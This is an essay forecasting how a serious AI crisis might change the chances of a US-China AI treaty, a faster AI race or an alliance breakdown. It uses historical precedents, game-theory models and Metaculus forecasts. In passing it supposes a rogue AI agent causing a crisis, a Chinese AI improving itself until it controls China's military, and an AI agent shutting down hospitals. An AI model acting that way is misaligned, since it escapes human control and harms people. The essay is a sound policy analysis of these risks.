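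Chernobyl led to an agreement even faster, though a weaker one. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days, and a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the government announced the accident. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that obliges a country to report any nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. The negotiators could work from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published the year before. Countries did not adopt an international convention on the safety of reactors themselves until 1994.

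The 1986 convention that followed the Chernobyl accident would not meet the treaty test. It did not limit what anyone could build, and the United States did not ratify it until September 1988, about five months after a deadline of two years from the accident would have passed.

In both cases governments quickly fixed the specific failure that had just frightened or embarrassed them. They set up a hotline after messages had traveled too slowly, and created a duty to report after the Soviet Union had stayed silent. Australia's review likewise recommended considering mandatory reporting after OpenAI was late to disclose the Medicare breach. If a worse incident began with a government or company hiding an intrusion, a notification duty would be the natural response.

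An AI crisis would attract public attention, and China and the United States already share some of the fear. Just before Donald Trump's visit to China in 2026, the official People's Daily described AI safety risks as a challenge for both countries, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*. In a US poll cited by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 76 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation.

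Drafts also exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. Its members would limit the computing power used to train models and track AI chips to check that nobody cheats. The proposal is mainly a response to the danger of humans losing control of AI, but it also appeals to fears of misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. A government could therefore support a halt without accepting the argument about loss of control. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests a milder version, which would restrict AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause a global disaster. Governments might find that easier to sign because most of the restrictions would take effect later,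 if at all.

### Why fear wasn't enough in 1946

The Baruch Plan failed despite public attention, widespread fear and a draft. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

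Part of the problem was *relative gains*, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival. Both countries might have been safer under the plan, but for years the Americans would have had the bomb and the Soviets would not. A treaty limiting AI has the same problem, because the country that is ahead fears losing its lead and the one behind fears never catching up.

Verification is probably harder for AI than for nuclear tests. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Tracking chips and inspecting how companies use them could help, but that would require the kind of access that negotiators for a full nuclear test ban couldn't agree on. An AI treaty would be easier to agree on, but would do less, if it covered only what outsiders can check, as the 1963 treaty did. It could, for example, cover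 the construction of the very largest data centres.

Even a signed agreement might not take effect. A formal US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. An American president can avoid the two-thirds rule with an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 for a temporary limit on nuclear missiles, which Congress approved by ordinary majorities. An executive agreement on AI would count as a binding treaty here, so a hostile Senate would not rule one out if the president wanted a deal.

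The Trump administration doesn't seem to want a binding treaty. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and an order that Trump signed in June only invites companies to submit powerful models for review, as Ferguson recounts. It would be odd for the administration to accept limits from China that it won't impose itself, although a deadly attack could change its position within days.

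Nathan Sears's *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), a dissertation on why states fail to unite against threats to all of humanity, gives a more general explanation. Sears argued that joint action depends on agreement among the great powers, but that they often come to see a shared danger as a matter of national security. One of his cases was the failure to control atomic energy. If he is right, a more frightening AI crisis won't necessarily make a treaty more likely, because leaders who fear each other may want more AI.

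### The shocks that people forget

Anyone who collected only shocks like Cuba would conclude that crises produce treaties. The next table adds some that didn't.

| Shock | What governments agreed within two years | Did the main rivals join a binding limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | Talks on international control, which failed | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A hotline and a partial test ban | Yes |
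| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | No |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | No new treaty on biological weapons | No |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A voluntary action plan on safety | No |
| WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, 2017 | A declaration on cyberspace, also called the Paris Call | No |
| Covid-19, 2020 | A decision to start negotiating | No |

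The anthrax case is particularly discouraging because talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons had collapsed a few months before the letters arrived, and even a deadly attack did not revive them. After Covid-19, governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had left the negotiations.

One of the seven shocks in the table was followed by a binding treaty, so Laplace's rule gives a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance that the next one will be. That is almost certainly too high, because the table is hand-picked and anyone would include the Cuban missile crisis because a treaty followed it. Adding ten lesser-known shocks with no treaty would cut the estimate to 2/19 (about 11 per cent). The cases also differ in an important way, since Fukushima and Covid-19 were not disputes between rivals. The test ban might have come without the missile crisis, because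 diplomats were already working on it.

### Is AI arms control a mistake?

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente (a relaxation of tension) based on AI arms control. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He also argues that less competition between the two countries would reduce the pressure on AI companies to behave badly. He does not predict an agreement, and saw little sign of one when he wrote in June 2026.

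Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the likelihood that a treaty will actually limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They argue that American courts and companies would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced them in China. Beijing is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They also argue that inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They think any such deal would hurt the United States, and would rather deny China chips, cloud services and expertise.

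Dodge and Hochberg's worry about cheating is serious, but their argument about verification is weaker. They want strict controls on chips because the most advanced ones come from a few suppliers, which would also help inspectors track the chips. They reply in effect that current controls leak, citing a Singapore case in which prosecutors accused three men of misstating where servers with restricted chips were going. Such leaks are a real problem for a treaty, but equally for the export controls they prefer.

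An estimate of "essentially zero" doesn't answer the question here, because a treaty would still count even if one country later cheated on it. The argument for that estimate does make a treaty less likely, since American senators who expect China to cheat will vote against one. But suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the argument is completely right and no treaty would follow, and that otherwise the chance of a treaty is 15 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 15 per cent, or 3 per cent, which is low but well above zero.

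### What the forecasts imply

Online forecasters have been fairly sceptical for years. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. It showed a 20 per cent chance by 2030 in October 2024 and 19 per cent in July 2025. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the figure at 16 per cent that August. Monitoring alone would count, so this is an easier test than a treaty that limits AI.

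Forecasters think a signature is considerably more likely than ratification. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both countries sign, and in January 2025 its 19 forecasters gave that a 35 per cent chance by 2030. Three months earlier, the forecast for both becoming parties was 20 per cent. Dividing 20 by 35 suggests about a 57 per cent chance that both countries would become parties in time if they signed in time. This ratio is rough because the two forecasts come from different questions and different months.

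In June 2026, forecasters on a newer Metaculus question gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, before 2029. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 7 per cent over two years. If 57 per cent of such agreements became binding on both countries in time, the chance of a treaty would be around 4 per cent.

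This estimate does not assume a crisis, but it already includes the possibility of one, so raising it to account for a possible crisis would count that possibility twice. It also predates the September summit. For comparison, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35 per cent chance that such an organisation would be created by then with at least three members from the G7 group of rich democracies. It would not have to include China or impose any limits. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a small betting market, gave a 23 per cent chance of an enforced halt by the end of 2033, which allows far more time.

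Time may be the main difficulty. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* considers how soon the two countries could agree to regulate the training of AI models after their policy elites became seriously worried about the risks. It cites the researcher Oliver Guest's estimate of roughly four years, though its own initial guess is one to two. Guest also gives a 70 per cent chance that an agreement could take legal force within six months of being reached. On his timetable, a treaty would normally miss the two-year deadline unless policy elites had become seriously worried well before the crisis.

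In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day forecasting workshop with about 20 participants. In one of their stories, terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning very large training runs. China resists at first but joins because its access to AI chips depends on it. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind, which makes it easier to persuade. China's position is now much stronger, so access to chips would be a weaker incentive. On average, only five or six people answered each forecasting question, and the organisers warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

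*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment on whether thinking about a crisis changes people's expectations. The 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended a strike. Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation over the next 100 years.

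| US–China cooperation within 100 years | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, and the combined result had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 25. That is weak evidence from so few people. The four answers also came from the same participants, so an optimistic mood could have raised all of them. More importantly, the test measured what people expect, not what governments do, and a century is a long time to predict. The most interesting result may be that 38 per cent of those who read the scenario chose war by authorising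 the strike, although the same scenario made cooperation seem more likely to the group as a whole.

### About 6 per cent

For a treaty to count, Washington and Beijing would have to open formal talks on binding limits, agree on a text, and both become parties within the two years. After a serious crisis, a 35 per cent chance of talks seems reasonable, since the two countries have already agreed to a dialogue but Trump opposes global rules. If they do negotiate, the chance of agreeing on a text in time may also be 35 per cent. The test ban treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but only because four years of work had preceded it. The forecasters' ratio suggested a 57 per cent chance that a signed treaty would bind both countries, and the shorter deadline lowers that to perhaps 50. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6 per cent chance of a binding treaty.

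These inputs are judgements. More pessimistic ones of 20, 20 and 40 per cent give just under 2 per cent, while 50, 50 and 60 per cent give 15 per cent, so a reasonable range is 2 to 15 per cent. Weaker agreements are much easier to reach. A working incident channel or a new joint declaration seems more likely than not. A binding duty to report AI incidents might have only a 15 per cent chance, mainly because ratification is slow.

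The chance of a treaty also depends on whom leaders blame. If a rogue agent caused the crisis, Washington and Beijing could see it as a common enemy, and 9 per cent might be fair. The chance might be 4 per cent if nobody knew who was responsible, and 2 per cent if either government blamed the other. Weighted by the same shares of crises as in the estimate for war, these figures also average about 6 per cent. The lowest figure is not lower still because Kennedy and Khrushchev signed a treaty within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, even though both knew whose missiles had caused it.

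## Would a crisis speed up the AI race?

A faster AI race is probably the most likely of the four branches, because the race is already under way. Niall Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that only money and physics limit the contest between the leading AI companies and the one between the United States and China. But this branch requires the race to speed up, which would be difficult because it is already so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. By this measure, the race had slowed before most of the 2026 break-ins came to light.

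### Signs of a faster race

| Measure | Sign of a faster race | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | AI budgets grow faster than before | Repairs and cyber defence may count as AI spending |
| Computing power | The doubling time falls well below nine months | Factories and power stations take years to build, so the change would show up late |
| Time between releases | Companies release major models more often | Companies can keep their best models for internal use |
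| Safety tests | Companies shorten or drop tests | Automation can also make a thorough test shorter |
| Military adoption | Armies put more AI systems into service | Existing wars may be the reason |

Someone who checks all five measures after a crisis will probably find at least one that sped up. If each had a 25 per cent chance of speeding up, and they were independent, the chance of at least one speeding up would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. The measures are related, so the real chance is lower, but forecasters should still choose which to use beforehand.

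Computing power sold worldwide and American military spending on AI would be a reasonable choice. Computing power might pass the test if its growth rose from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, cutting the doubling time from nine months to about seven and a half. Military spending might pass if its growth rose from 20 to 30 per cent a year.

### RAND's two-country game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simple game to work out when countries race. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. They choose once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The game has four quantities:

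- *A* is the prize for developing AGI first.
- *B* is the smaller payoff for coming second, which comes from using the technology once the other country has built it.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace still wins against one that accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost of the extra danger, such as losing control of the AI. Both countries pay it if either accelerates.

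Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The second is larger when

```
(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c
```

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. If this product exceeds the cost, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off if neither did.

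If the harm is larger, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. But if the rival races, racing is still the best reply, because both countries will suffer *c* anyway and the country's choice affects only who wins. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too.

As an example with invented numbers, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 0.3 and *c* 10 before a crisis. Racing alone then brings an advantage of 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than the cost. A crisis might raise the feared cost to 25. It might also persuade leaders that AI is a more powerful weapon than they had thought, and so raise the prize to 180. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

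| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Best reply to a rival that holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Race |
| Higher feared cost | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 | Hold back |
| Higher feared cost and bigger prize | 100 | 107 | 43 | 75 | Race |

The same crisis can therefore speed up or slow down the race between the two countries. Even without a larger prize, the gap between *A* and *B* widens if losing looks worse, as it might to a country that blames its rival for an attack.

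Blame also affects how far a country trusts its rival to hold back. In the middle row, a country that holds back gains 9 if its rival does too, but loses 16 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 16/25, or 64 per cent. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, without giving numbers, that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A cyberattack that Washington attributed to Beijing could raise the feared cost and still lead to a race, because it would destroy Washington's confidence that Beijing would hold back.

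Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If a steady pace earns more than a rushed one, these returns can keep both countries from racing even when the prize alone would tempt them to. Suppose racing has a net advantage of 6, as before the crisis, and the steady pace earns 1 more per round. Restraint holds if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but fails if the chance is 20 per cent. A crisis that makes AGI seem closer could therefore speed up the race even if it changes neither the prize nor the danger.

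Some of these results depend on the questionable assumption that one racing country causes as much danger as two. Suppose instead that a second racer added another 25 to the harm. A country facing a racing rival would then avoid 25 by holding back and give up only 16, so it would hold back whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limits, along with the assumption that both governments see the risks and benefits the same way.

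### Enmity and safety

An older model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, assumes there is a race and predicts how much safety the competitors will sacrifice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its terms. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions, and taking precautions slows it down. All the teams share one level of *enmity*, a number *e* from 0 to 1 that measures how much they would mind a rival's victory. At 0 they would be as happy with a rival's safe AI as with their own, and at 1 they would consider a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

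Suppose that full safety reduces capability by one unit, and everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the team behind can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, it can expect a value of (1 − *e*) × *s* from the leader's AI, where *e* is enmity. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a crisis raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

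In this model, a crisis could make the race more dangerous without any rise in spending or computing power. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, summarise the 2016 paper as finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress also makes a catastrophe more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. An incident that revealed how good a foreign AI model was could have this effect. The RAND game adds the decision whether to race at all, which the older model leaves out.

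### The argument that restraint is rational

Several writers argued in 2026 that countries could hold back out of self-interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for the United States and China. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe would have to be for mutual restraint to be stable. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, while a country that builds it alone causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise wins. If the catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*).

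The threshold is 50 per cent for a leader who thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good. It falls to 10 per cent if the leader thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if 99 times as bad. A crisis that raised a leader's estimate of the risk from 5 to 15 per cent would therefore make restraint stable if the threshold were 10 per cent. One reader objected that a leader could see winning as just as good as a catastrophe is bad, for example by hoping that AI will defeat ageing.

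The most detailed version of the argument is Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing removes it. The result depends mainly on how bad leaders think the catastrophe would be and on how far ahead one country is:

- If leaders fear it enough, both countries pause.
- If they fear it less and the countries are nearly level, both race.
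- In some cases each would pause if it trusted the other to, as in the RAND game with a high cost.
- In others the leading country pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

On this model, the effect on the race depends heavily on the kind of crisis. A rogue agent mostly makes leaders more afraid of losing control. Theft of a leading model also brings the thief closer to the front-runner, and the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly equal. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) says he thinks China's AI industry is already approaching parity with America's.

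Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. They cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. But public fear affects the race only if governments share it or respond to it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues the opposite, that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) won't stop a race for AGI. A shared catastrophe would hurt a country whether it had raced or waited, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The paper says that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, while its own model describes a race already under way. But *c* also makes no difference in the RAND game once the rival is racing.

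The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a country can still make the world safer by slowing down alone. Slowing down can help if a second racer adds to the danger or if the rival would also slow down, but not if the rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. The view that it can help seems more realistic for the two years after a crisis, because governments can watch each other and change course. But *Strategic Preemption* gives a good reason not to expect fear alone to stop them from racing.

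### Sputnik

A shock has sped up a technological race before. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had been planning its own since 1955, but the rocket exploded in its first launch attempt that December. In 1958 the US government set up an agency for advanced military research and a space agency, NASA. Spending by NASA and its predecessor rose from about $90 million in 1958 to about $400 million in 1960, an increase that would easily pass a two-year test like the one for AI.

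Americans also came to believe that they were behind in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower doubted it, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead. People's beliefs about their rival's strength shaped the arms race, and they would probably shape the AI race after a crisis too.

Sputnik, however, did no harm. In RAND's terms, it raised the prize for winning and left the shared cost almost unchanged, whereas an AI crisis might raise both. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station is closer to an example of a higher shared cost. It frightened the public without giving a rival any advantage, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. Orders had already collapsed before the accident, though, so it only partly explains the gap.

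### Calls to slow down

Fear of AI rose sharply in the summer of 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting that month.

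These calls for restraint are some of the best evidence that incidents can make slowing down more attractive, even to people who profit from speed. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, links the alarm to a series of incidents and to new warnings from researchers. But an executive who asks for a rule that binds everyone isn't promising to slow down alone, and Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could prevent a slowdown.

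*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen it to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than either number. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

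Even a large cut in research might be hard to notice. If the companies cut the share of computing power that they use for research from 50 to 25 per cent, the 18 months would lengthen to only about 22, because the model assumes that their total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. All three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Only the SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill on the first day of a crisis, those measures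 would have only six months to affect the race before the two years were over.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties without being told to. *Strategic Preemption* favours this kind of liability because a developer that pays for its own failures no longer shares the loss equally with its rivals. But the liability would have to be enormous. In the paper's two-competitor case, it is twice the loss that the catastrophe causes each competitor.

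### Pressing ahead

Washington's main response so far does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

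On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more independent. Basu notes a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. OpenAI kept expanding despite a summer of embarrassing break-ins.

The chip rule of November 2026 is harder to interpret. Since 19 November, companies have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This closes a route Chinese developers had taken to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

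The rule may slow Chinese AI but still intensify the rivalry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be more careful when its lead grows but must be less careful when enmity rises. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Beijing would also have more reason to spend on its own chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

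AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to a crisis. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Armies are adopting AI because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon planned to raise drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which Charles Ferguson considers far too few. If an AI crisis happened next month, these trends would continue, and people could easily mistake them for its effects.

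### Roughly three chances in ten

Without a crisis, there might be a 25 per cent chance that growth in computing power or American military spending on AI would speed up enough over two years to pass the test. Growth rates change a lot from year to year and either measure would count, which raises the chance, but the previous two years would set a demanding standard.

The effect of a crisis on the chance of a faster race would depend mainly on who was blamed. If leaders blamed a hostile state, they would see more to gain from winning and trust would collapse, so a 50 per cent chance seems fair. If they couldn't agree on who was responsible, the chance might be 35 per cent. If they blamed a rogue agent, criminals or a friendly country's company, restraint would be easier, and the chance might fall to 20 per cent, slightly below what it would be without a crisis. Weighting these three cases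 at 20, 30 and 50 per cent, as in the estimates for war and a treaty, gives an average of about 30 per cent.

These figures are judgements, and reasonable people could choose quite different numbers. Choosing 30, 20 and 10 per cent for the three groups would give an average of 17 per cent, while 70, 50 and 35 would give about 47. A range of 15 to 50 per cent therefore seems right, which makes a faster race unlikely but not very rare. Most of the chance comes from military spending, because Congress can vote for more money within months, while a new chip factory probably wouldn't open within the two years.

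## Could a crisis break an alliance?

Allies can quarrel badly and still keep their treaty. The table separates a breakdown, as defined here, from milder damage.

| What happens | Example | Breakdown? |
|---|---|---|
| A member withdraws from a defence treaty or formally suspends its obligations | The United States ended its treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980 | Yes |
| A member stops sharing intelligence or technology, or closes its bases to an ally | France told allied troops to leave in 1966 | No |
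| The treaty stays in force, but members doubt that their allies would honour it | European doubts about Washington in 2026 | No |

Doubt about whether a member will keep its commitments can do most of the harm to an alliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary* argues that Donald Trump could cripple the alliance just by saying he wouldn't honour American obligations. The Quincy Institute likewise thinks that a formal American withdrawal is unlikely, and that the transatlantic relationship could become unviable without one. A president's remark to reporters would not count as a breakdown here, but a written notice to the other members would.

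### How a crisis could divide allies

A company or agency in one country might harm an ally. The Medicare breach was a nearly harmless case. Suppose an American company's AI agent shut down hospitals in an allied country and people died. The ally would want the company's records, compensation and perhaps arrests, and Washington might refuse in order to protect the company's secrets. The ally could then ban American models from government computers, or even close a base. But its leaders would leave the treaty only if they believed they were safer without American protection, and a company's mistake would give them little reason to believe that. A deliberate attack by an American intelligence agency would be much harder to forgive.

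The leading power might also keep its best AI from its allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the US directive of 12 June applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy, and that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. Anthropic responded by disabling the two models for all users, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026), so at first American customers lost them too. A similar order would cause more resentment if it came during a wave of AI-enabled attacks and left only Americans with the models that could find and repair the weaknesses.

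Nuclear history suggests that allies who lose access to a technology tend to build their own. In 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear research with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. Britain started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952. It still became a founding member of NATO in 1949, and the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958.

Finally, allies might disagree about whom to blame or how to retaliate. Washington could blame China for an attack and ask to use bases in Japan, while Tokyo thought a rogue agent was responsible. The best evidence might come from secret sources that the Americans wouldn't share. Refusing to help wouldn't necessarily violate a treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, obliges each member to assist an ally under attack, but only with "such action as it deems necessary".

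Allies often fail to keep their promises in war. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that they honoured about 75 per cent of their commitments. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found only 50 per cent. Both figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because an attacker is more likely to start a war when it expects its victim's allies to stay out, and the data don't include the wars that reliable allies deterred.

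NATO went through a dispute of this kind in 2026, over the war with Iran. Trump again threatened to leave the alliance after allies did not help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The United States announced it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, and in June the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026). That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* described the rift as speeding up the American pullback.

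The treaty has survived so far. NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) describes an "outstanding meeting" between Trump and the alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, on 25 November. NATO's *Remarks* (2026) shows that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, attended a meeting of NATO foreign ministers a week later. Friendly statements are easy to make, but a government about to leave would have little reason to make them. In August Charles Kupchan, a former White House adviser, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* that growing defence budgets and lasting common interests made NATO more likely to endure than to collapse.

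### How often alliances end

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project collects data on military alliances since 1815. According to QoG's *Member of an Alliance*, the project defines an alliance as any formal agreement in which independent states promise to work together militarily if a conflict threatens or breaks out.

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, used these data to study 304 alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989. In 105 cases a member broke a major promise or left early, which Leeds and Savun call a violation. In another 75 the members renegotiated their main obligations. Forty-seven alliances ran their full term, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or continued under a new treaty with the same main obligations.

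Violations are the closest match to a breakdown. There were 105 violations over about 3,878 alliance-years (an alliance-year is one alliance lasting one year), or 2.7 per cent a year and 5.3 per cent over two years. The true rate may be slightly lower, because the 105 violations may include some from the 15 alliances, out of 304, whose years were not counted.

Some alliances are much more fragile than others. The next table shows Leeds and Savun's estimates as multipliers of the yearly risk of violation, so 0.5 means half the risk and 2 means twice the risk.

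| Feature of the alliance | Multiplies the yearly risk by |
|---|---|
| Democratic members | 0.45 |
| One major power and one minor power | 0.41 |
| The treaty also covers non-military cooperation | 0.38 |
| A member has formed a new alliance with an outsider | 2.2 |
| A member's political system has changed | 1.8 |
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10 per cent | 2.5 |
| The treaty requires military coordination in peacetime | 2.0 |

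AI could change the balance of power between allies. Leeds and Savun find that a break is two and a half times as likely once a member's power has changed by more than 10 per cent since the year the alliance began. America's share of world power has changed by far more than that since 1949, so NATO has had this risk factor for decades and a shift caused by AI would not introduce it.

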